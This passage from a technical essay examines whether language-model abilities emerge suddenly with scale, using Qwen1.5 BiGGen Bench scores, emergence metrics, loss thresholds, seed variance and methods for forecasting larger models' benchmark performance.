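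For BiGGen Bench, the data for a proper test are public. AIMS's *BiGGen-Bench*, a Stanford University dataset, contains the marks for 76,555 answers from the 103 models, along with the judges' full written output. If every model had answered all 765 questions, there would be 78,795 answers. The difference is 2,240, exactly the number that would be missing if 32 base models had each skipped the 70 multilingual questions. This confirms the higher count of base models.

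A researcher could run the comparison in four steps:

1. Choose the pass mark before looking at the results. A mark of 5 is the closest match to full success, and a mark of 4 would show how much the choice matters.
2. For each model and capability, calculate the mean mark and the share of passes from the same judgments by the same judge.
3. Plot both against log₁₀(N) for the Qwen1.5 base models, then for the other families. A straight line is a reasonable first fit for the mean. The share of passes needs an S-shaped curve, because it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%.
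4. Compare the irregularities in each curve with the effect of chance. With 100 questions and a true pass rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is 4 percentage points. With the ten questions of a single task it is about 13 points, too much to tell a jump from noise.

This test would still use marks that the judge gave with a five-level rubric. A judge choosing only between pass and fail might draw the line elsewhere, so a stronger version would have it mark the answers again as pass or fail. For mathematics problems with a single correct result, a researcher could skip the judge and compare each final answer with the reference.

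## Checking for jumps that graded scores leave in place

Graded marks do not guarantee a smooth curve. If a model family gains an ability all at once, a five-level rubric will show a jump too. A researcher can look for one in five steps:

1. Plot each capability separately, because an average shrinks any jump that occurs in only one of them.
2. Divide the gain between each pair of neighbouring sizes by its standard error, which measures how much the gain might change with a different set of questions.
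3. Fit both a straight line and an S-curve, and compare how far each misses the scores with the misses that chance would produce.
4. Sort the questions by difficulty and plot easy and hard ones separately.
5. Repeat the test on models of the same size trained from different random seeds. A seed sets a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training data.

The published BiGGen Bench averages are enough for the first three steps. The last two need individual marks or new training runs, but other studies have tried those steps on other tests.

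### Tool usage in Qwen1.5

In the Qwen1.5 base models, tool usage comes closest to showing a jump. Its scores from 0.5B to 72B are 1.275, 1.525, 1.900, 2.487, 2.913, 2.925 and 2.987. Allowing for rounding, all seven are multiples of 1/80, so the test evidently has 80 questions.

When the average is near the middle of a five-mark scale, the marks for single answers typically have a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.4. If the standard deviation is 1.3, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of 1.3/√80, or 0.145. A gain is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is √2 × 0.145, or about 0.21.

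| Step | Gain | Gain on the fitted line | Gain per tenfold increase in N | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 1.8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 1.8B to 4B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4B to 7B | 0.59 | 0.22 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 7B to 14B | 0.43 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 14B to 32B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 32B to 72B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The gain per tenfold increase in parameters rises to a peak between 4B and 7B and then falls almost to zero, as in an S-curve. Only the steps from 4B to 7B and from 7B to 14B exceed two standard errors. The first step may be clearer than it looks, because a model that averages 1.275 gets mostly ones, so the standard deviation of its marks can't exceed 1.0.

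The gain from the 4B model to the 7B model is 2.9 standard errors, which is good evidence that the 7B model is better. To count as a jump, though, the gain has to exceed the trend. The straight line predicts a gain of 0.22 marks for that step, and the observed gain exceeds that by 0.36 marks, or 1.8 standard errors. With six steps, chance would produce at least one excess that large about one time in five.

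This calculation treats the two models' marks as independent, although both models answered the same questions. If their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.15, the excess becomes 2.5 standard errors, and chance is a much weaker explanation. Anyone can use the public marks to calculate the standard error without assuming independence, by taking the difference between the two models' marks on each question and dividing the standard deviation of those differences by √80.

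The flattening at the top is clearer than the jump. From 14B to 72B, the line predicts a gain of 0.66, but the score rises by only 0.075. The shortfall is 2.8 standard errors even if the marks are independent.

An S-curve fitted by least squares rises from about 1.3 to 3.0, with its midpoint near 5B parameters. Its squared errors sum to 0.014, compared with 0.29 for the line. Random variation in the choice of questions would produce a sum of about 0.11 if the line were correct and 0.06 if the S-curve were correct, since the S-curve has four adjustable constants instead of two. The line's error is therefore larger than expected from chance, while the S-curve's is small enough to suggest that, with only seven points, it is partly fitting noise.

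Even if the S-curve is right, the ability does not appear suddenly. The middle 80% of the rise spans about 2B to 13B parameters, a sixfold range that includes two of the tested models (4B and 7B). Someone who had tested only the 0.5B and 1.8B models would have underestimated the 7B model, but scores had already begun to rise at 4B. The flat start may also be partly due to the scoring scale, since no answer can score below 1.

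#### Safety as a warning

The safety score falls from 3.10 at 7B to 2.58 at 14B, then rises to 3.33 at 32B. With about 75 questions and the same spread of marks, the fall is about 2.5 standard errors. If safety marks cluster at 1 and 5, because a model either refuses a harmful request or complies, the spread is wider and the fall could be less than two standard errors.

No theory of emergence predicts that doubling a model's size will lower its score by half a mark. If the fall is real, something other than size caused it, perhaps the training data, the way the model handled the three worked examples in the prompt, or luck in that training run. The standard errors above allow only for the choice of questions, so they don't cover such causes. Causes that can lower a score by 0.52 can also produce a rise of 0.59 elsewhere.

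The average over eight capabilities hides the steep rise in tool usage and the fall in safety. It rises by about 0.16 from 4B to 7B, and the other capabilities have their steepest gains at different model sizes. For example, grounding rises most steeply between 7B and 14B, and reasoning between 1.8B and 4B.

### The emergence score

Inspecting curves one by one is slow and subjective, so the developers of BIG-Bench devised a number for it. They called it breakthroughness, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it the emergence score:

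E = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

The steps are the changes in score between neighbouring model sizes. E is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. A curve that is flat except for one large jump has a small median step and a large range, so E is large. If seven models scored 1.30, 1.35, 1.40, 2.90, 2.95, 3.00 and 3.05, the range would be 1.75 and the median step 0.05, so E would be 1.75 / 0.05 = 35. The BIG-Bench plot by Schaeffer and colleagues has an axis that runs to 600.

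For tool usage, the range is 2.987 − 1.275, or 1.712. The six steps, from smallest to largest, are 0.012, 0.062, 0.25, 0.375, 0.426 and 0.587. The median squared step is the average of the middle two squares, 0.0625 and 0.1406, which is 0.1016. Its square root is 0.319, so E is 1.712/0.319, or about 5.4. The same calculation gives about 5.2 for reasoning. A perfectly even climb over seven sizes would give 6, because the range would be six times the size of each step.

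By this measure, tool usage looks slightly less sudden than an even climb and hardly different from reasoning. One reason the S-shape has so little effect is that the formula ignores the distance between sizes. It treats the step from 0.5B to 1.8B like the step from 4B to 7B, although the first is more than twice as long on a logarithmic axis. The gain from 4B to 7B is 2.3 times the gain from 0.5B to 1.8B, but more than five times as large per tenfold increase in size.

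The median also detects jumps poorly when there are few models. With six steps, E is large only if at least four of them are small compared with the range. The rise in tool usage spans four steps, leaving only two flat ones. Adding models below 0.5B or above 72B would probably add flat steps and raise E, even though the existing models' scores would stay the same. When scores rise evenly, E equals the number of sizes minus one, so its values aren't comparable between families with different numbers of models.

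BIG-Bench has a companion measure, linearity, which divides the same range by the root of the mean squared step. Large steps weigh more in this mean, so a jump lowers the result. An even climb would score 6, while tool usage scores 4.9 and reasoning 5.3. Tool usage scores lower, as expected, but the gap is too small to mean much. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a high emergence score only as a hint.

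### Jumps in classification tasks

Wei and colleagues considered whether the lack of partial credit explains the jumps, and called this explanation incomplete at best. Many of their examples are classification tasks, in which a model picks one of several options and there are no steps to give credit for. The jumps also remained when they rescored three text-writing tasks with measures that reward partly correct wording, such as BLEU and ROUGE. They add that even for problems with several steps, the lack of partial credit would not explain why the quality of those steps suddenly rises above chance.

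Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking has its own threshold, and that jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They also count one version of ROUGE among the measures that distort gradual progress, so a jump that remains after rescoring with it could still come from the measure.

Wei and colleagues' own data partly support this reply. They measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answer in six BIG-Bench tasks, and it improved with size even among models, of up to 27B parameters, whose accuracy was still near chance. But on the three classification tasks, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, which Wei and colleagues attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two losses moved together up to a certain model size, and accuracy rose substantially when they diverged.

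A model's loss can improve just because the model becomes less overconfident. Suppose that on two-option questions, one model puts 98% on an option chosen at random, and another always puts 50% on each. Neither knows anything about the answers. The first model's average loss on the correct answer is 1.97, because its loss is very high whenever it is wrong, while the second's is 0.69. A curve through these two models would improve smoothly, though neither has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Much of the remaining dispute is about which continuous score fairly measures the ability.

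### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

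On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematics word problems). On these, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually. Another 28 models, with 0.3B to 6B parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

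To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct option and the Brier score summed over all four options. The probability started to improve at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect learning. A model that ignores the question has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it always puts 100% on option A, and 0.75 if it always puts 25% on each option. Only scores below 0.75 therefore show any ability, and those appeared only once the loss had fallen below the threshold.

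They interpret the smooth LaMDA curves the same way. They suspect that those Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, on the four tasks shown, only the largest model scored better than assigning equal probability to every option, and the smooth part of each curve comes from models becoming less overconfident.

This is a serious objection to using the Brier score as proof that a jump was an illusion, but defenders of the metric explanation still have several replies. Du and colleagues tried continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice exams, so exact-match marking could still account for the flat stretch on GSM8K. On the exams, a model has to connect its knowledge to the option letters. If it knows the answer but not the format, the probability it assigns to the letter C may not reflect that knowledge. Scores also climb gradually once they leave chance, so the curve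 bends rather than jumps.

A loss threshold implies a size threshold only if the amount of training data stays fixed. Du and colleagues use the relation L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that extra size cannot remove and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability begins at loss η, it begins at

N* = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

More training tokens lower L∞, which lowers N*, so a model trained for longer gains the same ability at a smaller parameter count. This fits the fall in published thresholds. The figure of 2.2 is specific to one set of training data and one tokenizer, so it can't be applied to another model family's loss.

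### Easy and hard questions that cancel

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models from about 20 families and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. They plotted performance against training compute and judged by eye that the jump started at about 3 × 10²² operations. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options.

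On the easiest questions, scores rose with compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest, they fell and then rose. Before the threshold, the fall on easy questions roughly offset the rise on hard ones, so the average stayed flat. The average rose sharply when scores on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found opposing trends like these, some of them mild, on six tasks with reported jumps, but not on three tasks that improve steadily with scale.

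One of the easy questions asks which of four products is made from cacao seeds. Three Pythia models trained on the same data gave chocolate a probability of 0.37 at 70M parameters, 0.71 at 160M and 0.32 at 1B. For hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn a misleading shortcut. One question asks where heat "doesn't flow", and the smaller models favoured an answer that would be right without the negation.

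The way they sorted the questions could produce part of this pattern. They ranked the questions by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted those same models. Suppose all of these models are guessing, and the mid-sized ones guess most confidently. Questions where those confident guesses happen to be right will end up in the easy group, and questions where they are wrong will end up in the hard group. The easy curve will then have a hump at the middle sizes and the hard curve a dip, and the two will cancel. The cacao probabilities look much like this. A fairer test would rank the questions with half the models and plot the other half.

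Whether a jump remains can also depend on the choice of metric. Persian-QA, a BIG-Bench task with a clear jump in accuracy, improves smoothly under Wu and Lo's score. For arithmetic, the jump remains under that score but disappears without the step that rescales the correct option's probability to its share among the options. For MMLU, the jump remains with or without rescaling. Wu and Lo prefer the rescaled version because it follows accuracy more closely.

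BiGGen Bench has too few questions to split into ten difficulty groups. With three groups of about 27 tool usage questions, the standard error would be about 0.25 marks for each group's average and 0.35 for its gain, so only opposing trends of more than about 0.7 marks would be distinguishable from noise. The difficulty ranking should come from models outside the family being plotted, to avoid the sorting problem.

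### One training run per size

Nearly every scaling curve uses one trained model at each size, so a chance difference between runs can look like an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few runs in between.

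As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result stayed low and then jumped. A researcher with one run per size usually gets something close to the most common result, and so sees a jump.

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 10%, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many runs rises in a straight line from 18% to 82%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump, with failures at every size below it and successes at every size above. The jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve on a counting task, where one series of runs jumped and another rose almost linearly with the same training data and settings.

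Exact-match marking does not cause the clusters. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, which takes the loss on the worst token in each answer and averages it over the answers.

Training large models from hundreds of seeds would cost too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 0.5B model, replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near 0% because they could not produce a valid option, while others reached 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss, a continuous measure, also had more than one peak across runs, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The training loss had only one peak. At 1.5B parameters,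 with the same mixture, every run scored near or above chance.

A continuous measure did not remove the discontinuity here, contrary to the central prediction of supporters of the metric explanation. They can still point out that the average over seeds is smooth, so the chance of success may be predictable even if the outcome of one run is not. They can also say that a patched 0.5B model is not a normally trained one, and that failing to produce a valid option is a problem of format rather than knowledge.

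These experiments also have a threshold, but at a smaller size than the visible jump. At the width tested, no model with fewer than three layers succeeded at addition from any seed. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, although most runs still failed until the models were deeper. Someone testing one model per size would probably have overestimated the size the task requires.

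Scores can also fall with size for the same reason. On the counting task, widening the network at first lowered average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. The fall in the Qwen1.5 safety score at 14B could be an unlucky run, and the steep rise in tool usage at 7B could be a lucky one. Each model in the family comes from a single run, so the published scores don't show whether luck or size caused these changes.

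The jump on MMLU remains in all three studies, making it the best-supported exception to the metric explanation. To do well on MMLU, a model must learn to answer with a letter, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump largely to that format. Free-form questions scored with rubrics don't require this, but a base model must still infer from a few examples what kind of answer to give.

### Many small jumps that add up to a smooth curve

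Average scores may rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for continuing a number sequence. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

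The model of scaling follows from one more assumption, that the usefulness of the pieces follows a power law. If the k-th piece matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network that has learned the first n pieces still makes avoidable errors on all the later ones. Adding up their shares gives a total proportional to n^−α. If each piece takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold about N/C of them, so

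L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^−α

This is the usual smooth scaling law, built entirely from all-or-nothing steps.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial test with 500 subtasks to show that a smooth total can hide jumps on individual subtasks. In each subtask, a small network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits, out of 100 zeros and ones, is odd or even. With the frequencies they chose (α = 0.4), the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the tenth about 1.4% and the hundredth about 0.05%. As the networks grew, the total loss fell along a rough power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed high and then dropped at some size. The hundredth subtask makes up so few of the examples that a drop on it would not be visible in the total.

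The pattern was less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19M to 6.4B parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens of text. Some tokens became predictable abruptly at one model size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting most tokens draws on many pieces of knowledge, which models acquire at different sizes. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest model seemed to predict them. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, where their theory implied −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

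They acknowledge that the idea may be wrong. Almost any curve is compatible with the theory if abrupt curves count as support and gradual ones are explained as many pieces acting together. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some abrupt drops could also be noise, since there was only one training run per model size. The S-shaped drops in the 2026 study of token-by-token learning fit the theory but do not prove it.

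*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with parameter count but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models gradually build up internal features, with little visible effect on performance, before they suddenly master a task. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites a rival account in which every skill improves smoothly and performance appears to jump only on tasks that need several skills at once, much as it does under exact-match scoring.

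Splitting results more finely could help decide between these accounts. If Michaud and colleagues are right, curves should become more abrupt as researchers move from capabilities to tasks to narrow groups of questions that depend on the same skill. Skills needed often in the training data should also appear in smaller models than rarely needed ones. On their account, a capability improves gradually when it depends on skills spread widely across the learning order, and suddenly when it depends on one skill or several learned close together. If individual skills instead improve smoothly, further splitting should eventually stop making the curves more abrupt, and continuous scores on questions that need only one skill should rise gradually.

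Between 4B and 7B, the total tool usage score over all 80 questions rose from 152 marks to 199, a gain of 47. If the questions form eight tasks of ten, a single task could have gained at most 40 marks, by going from all ones to all fives, so at least two tasks must have improved. The gain could still have come from a jump in one skill that several tasks share, such as writing a function call in the required format.

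The public marks would show only roughly which tasks' scores changed. With ten questions per task and the same spread of marks, the standard error of a gain is about 0.6 marks, so a one-mark rise could be due to chance. Detecting a rise of that size at three standard errors would take about 30 questions per task.

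## Predicting the score of a larger model

A scaling curve can fit the tested models closely, with a high R², and still mispredict the score of a larger one. To test its forecasts, a researcher has to fit the curve without some of the models and compare its predictions with their scores. The models left out should be the largest ones, because the curve is meant to predict scores beyond the tested range.

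### Hiding the two largest Qwen1.5 models

The Qwen1.5 base models allow a small test of this kind. A line fitted to the five models from 0.5B to 14B gives 1.83 + 0.99·log₁₀(N) for reasoning (R² = 0.99) and 1.43 + 1.16·log₁₀(N) for tool usage (R² = 0.91). The table shows the line for each capability extended to 32B and 72B.

| Capability | Score at 14B | Forecast, 32B | Actual, 32B | Forecast, 72B | Actual, 72B |
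|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 3.54 | 3.78 | 3.33 | 4.13 | 3.49 |
| Instruction following | 3.41 | 3.73 | 3.64 | 4.03 | 3.60 |
| Planning | 3.16 | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.99 | 3.50 |
| Reasoning | 3.00 | 3.32 | 3.31 | 3.67 | 3.25 |
| Refinement | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| Safety | 2.58 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.49 | 3.94 |
| Theory of mind | 3.16 | 3.47 | 3.33 | 3.78 | 3.38 |
| Tool usage | 2.91 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.58 | 2.99 |

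The reasoning forecast is almost exact for 32B but 0.42 marks too high for 72B, which is about five times the size of the largest fitted model. The tool usage forecast for 72B is 0.59 marks too high. Seven of the eight forecasts for 72B are too high. Safety is the exception, because the low score at 14B pulled its fitted line down.

A forecast should also beat the crudest guess, which is that a larger model will score the same as the 14B one. At 32B, the fitted line is closer to the actual score than this guess in five of the eight capabilities, but at 72B the guess is closer in seven.

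The scatter of the five points gives a rough estimate of how far off the predictions could be. For reasoning, a standard 95% prediction interval for the 72B model runs from about 3.3 to 4.0, and the actual score falls just below it. For tool usage, the interval runs from about 2.4 to 4.8, which includes the actual score but also covers most of the upper half of the scale. Both intervals assume that the straight line continues, so they don't account for the risk that it bends.

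A test like this is fair only if the researcher chooses the formula before seeing the hidden scores. Otherwise the researcher can easily pick a curve that happens to flatten in the right place. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto took this precaution in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They also published the formulas in May 2024, then checked them that September against 20 models released in the meantime.

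### Why the forecasts were too high

The real scores flattened much earlier than the scale's upper limit of 5 would require, so the limit does not explain the misses. The straight line for reasoning does pass 5, at about 1,550B parameters, but if the limit were the cause, a curve that stays between 1 and 5 should predict better. Such a curve can be made by fitting a straight line to log[(s − 1)/(5 − s)], where s is the score, and converting the result back to marks. For the 72B model, it predicts 3.86 for reasoning and 4.04 for tool usage, both worse than the straight line's predictions. The five fitted scores lie in the lower half of the scale, where an S-curve is still getting steeper.

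GPT-4-Turbo marked all these answers and gave the chat version of the 72B model a higher score for reasoning, 3.68, so these scores had not hit a ceiling caused by a strict judge. There could still be a ceiling on part of the test if the 14B model already earned fives on the easier questions, because a larger model could then improve only on the harder ones. The public marks for each question would show whether this happened.

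Differences in the amount of training data explain part of the forecast error. Ruan and colleagues list 2.4 trillion training tokens for the Qwen1.5 models up to 4B, 4 trillion for those from 7B to 32B, and only 3 trillion for the 72B model. The 72B model therefore has 2.25 times as many parameters as the 32B model but used only 1.7 times as much training compute, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. Fitting the same five models against the logarithm of compute lowers the 72B forecasts to 3.47 for reasoning and 3.38 for tool usage, which removes about half of the error for reasoning and a third for tool usage.

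Something specific to the 72B base model may also have lowered its reasoning score. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks with fixed answers. Accuracy rose from 50.4% at 14B to 67.5% at 32B, then fell to 58.8% at 72B. The 72B model still beat the 32B one on MMLU and math word problems, and the chat versions improved on BIG-Bench Hard, from 68.6% at 32B to 71.7% at 72B. The base model reasoned poorly on two very different tests, which suggests that the judge was not the main cause. The model may have had trouble with the prompt format, which post-training could have fixed.

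### From a predictable loss to an unpredictable accuracy

Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for a reason of their own, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They follow the calculation that turns a model's loss on one question into a right or wrong answer:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
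2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Count the answer as right if that share is larger than any other option's.

The first two steps involve only the correct option, but from the third step on, the result also depends on the wrong options. A hypothetical question with two options shows what can go wrong.

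| Model | Probability of correct option | Probability of wrong option | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | right |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.06 | 40% | wrong |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.05 | 62% | right |

The probability of the correct option doubles with each increase in model size. But only the small and large models answer correctly, because in the medium model the probability of the wrong option also rises, and it exceeds that of the correct one.

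Schaeffer and colleagues measured the size of this effect using five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each step. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log-probability of the correct option. After the third step, only about 40% did, and the correlations were lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

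Adding more questions does not necessarily solve the problem. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them overtakes the correct option, so these shifts do not simply cancel out. Forecasting accuracy would require a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, which may help with forecasting, but at any given probability for the correct option, those of the wrong options vary by several orders of magnitude.

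This result does not transfer directly to free-form answers marked with a rubric, which have no list of wrong options. But a related problem remains. If a model samples its answers at random, its expected mark on a question is

expected mark = Σ P(a) × mark(a)

where the sum runs over every answer a that the model might write. Suppose the probability of an excellent answer rises from 1% to 2%. The expected mark depends far more on whether the other 98% of answers deserve a 2 or a 3. A model's loss on one reference answer therefore cannot determine its mark.

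The formula also gives a reason for optimism, because it has no step that compares options and keeps only the top one, so a small shift in probability produces a small shift in the expected mark. But a judge model adds its own errors. Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tests, so it is still unknown how much of the correlation with compute remains in rubric marks.

### How reliable the forecasts have been

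*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to pretraining loss. A simple formula fitted the results closely on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, scattered widely, or rose along a steep S-curve.

The 39% is the share of good fits, not of successful forecasts. A curve that fits smaller models closely can still mispredict a larger one, as the Qwen1.5 reasoning line did, while a steep S-curve can be predictable with enough data near the bend. The earlier study also found clearer trends in averages over many tasks, which is consistent with the pattern in BiGGen Bench.

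The result for a task also depends on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two studies had in common. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give better results on a question-answering test.

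#### Positive results

Predictions are better when the training method stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who fitted accuracy directly to training compute. With a fixed training method, accuracy often follows a simple power law that extrapolates reliably. A developer can meet this condition by training a planned series of models, but it usually doesn't hold across public models from different developers.

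Zhang and colleagues use public models to estimate the score that the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, which is easier than predicting a particular model's score. For each of six benchmarks, they fit an S-curve that about 98% of models should score below. Their data cover about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 that they tested themselves.

The curves were fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve more often than they should have. The tests only covered amounts of compute that the earlier models had also used, so they show that a curve can hold for some months, but not that it can predict the score of a model larger than any before.

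The study also found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the boundary for post-trained models almost always rose with compute. The Qwen1.5 results on BIG-Bench Hard follow the same pattern. If the pattern holds for rubric scores, the scores of the best chat models of each size may be easier to forecast than those of individual base models.

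In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use the early part of a training run to forecast the model's performance at the end. They have the model read a worked solution, usually written by a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token, for example by checking whether the token is among its top five guesses. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly, so this measure can improve while accuracy is stuck at chance. They build 80 such measures and choose the one that best predicts the later parts of the run completed so far.

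They tested this on a single 7B model, using checkpoints up to 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measure was the most accurate on five of the ten tests. On the easier version of ARC, it was off by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1.

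Patel and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts extend from small models to large ones, and they did not try open-ended writing. BiGGen Bench would suit such a test because every question comes with a reference answer for the model to read.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, train a neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a simple formula. The network takes a model's accuracy over the first 20% of training, along with the model's predictions for individual tokens, and predicts its accuracy for the rest of training. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for an S-curve, even though the S-curve was given the model's future loss. The S-curve's errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of familiar ones, so a formula that works well within one family may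 do badly on another developer's models.

### Rating what each question demands

An average score doesn't show which questions a larger model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tries to predict success on each question. Unlike the rubrics in BiGGen Bench, its 18 rubrics describe how much a question demands of whoever answers it, not the quality of an answer.

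*Scales++* (2025), a later study, uses 16 of these scales, which cover demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal expression, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other minds. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. A physics problem might get a 4 for scientific knowledge, a 3 for quantitative reasoning, and a 0 for understanding other minds.

The General Scales team tested their 15 models on 63 tasks. They measured each model's ability level, which is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. They also trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's ratings whether a model would answer it correctly. The ratings include how hard the question is to guess. The assessor predicted this better than programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

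The ability levels rise clearly with parameter count, and the team also used them to study how size, written-out reasoning and distillation affect knowledge, reasoning and metacognition. Such effects can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that the attainable score of 13B-parameter models on difficult mathematics rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder, knowledge-heavy version of MMLU, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A small model can apparently catch up in mathematics through better training, but it is harder to make up for having less room to store facts.

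Ability levels could help with forecasting because they are easier to extend than percentages. Suppose a model with ability θ answers a question of demand d correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ − d)))

and that ability rises by one level with each tenfold increase in size. This invented example has only one kind of demand.

| Parameter count | Ability | Success at demand 3 | Success at demand 5 |
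|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10B | 3 | 50% | 2% |
| 100B | 4 | 88% | 12% |

Someone who had tested only the two smaller models could extend the ability line to 4 and predict both success rates for the 100B model. Extending the percentages in a straight line would give 88% for the easier questions, which happens to be right, but only about 3% for the harder ones. The advantage of using ability disappears if ability stops rising steadily. The assessor cannot detect that in advance because it learns from existing models, so a forecast for an untrained model still needs an assumption about how ability grows.

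### Weighting the loss by what each token requires

Ge and colleagues start from the loss instead. The usual average treats every token alike, although predicting the next word of a set phrase takes little ability and predicting the result of a calculation takes a lot. They give each token a weight, and choose the weights so that the weighted loss tracks accuracy on a particular benchmark:

C = −(1/n) Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

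Here p is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ, wᵢ is the token's weight, and n is the number of characters in the text. An S-curve then maps the score C to a predicted accuracy.

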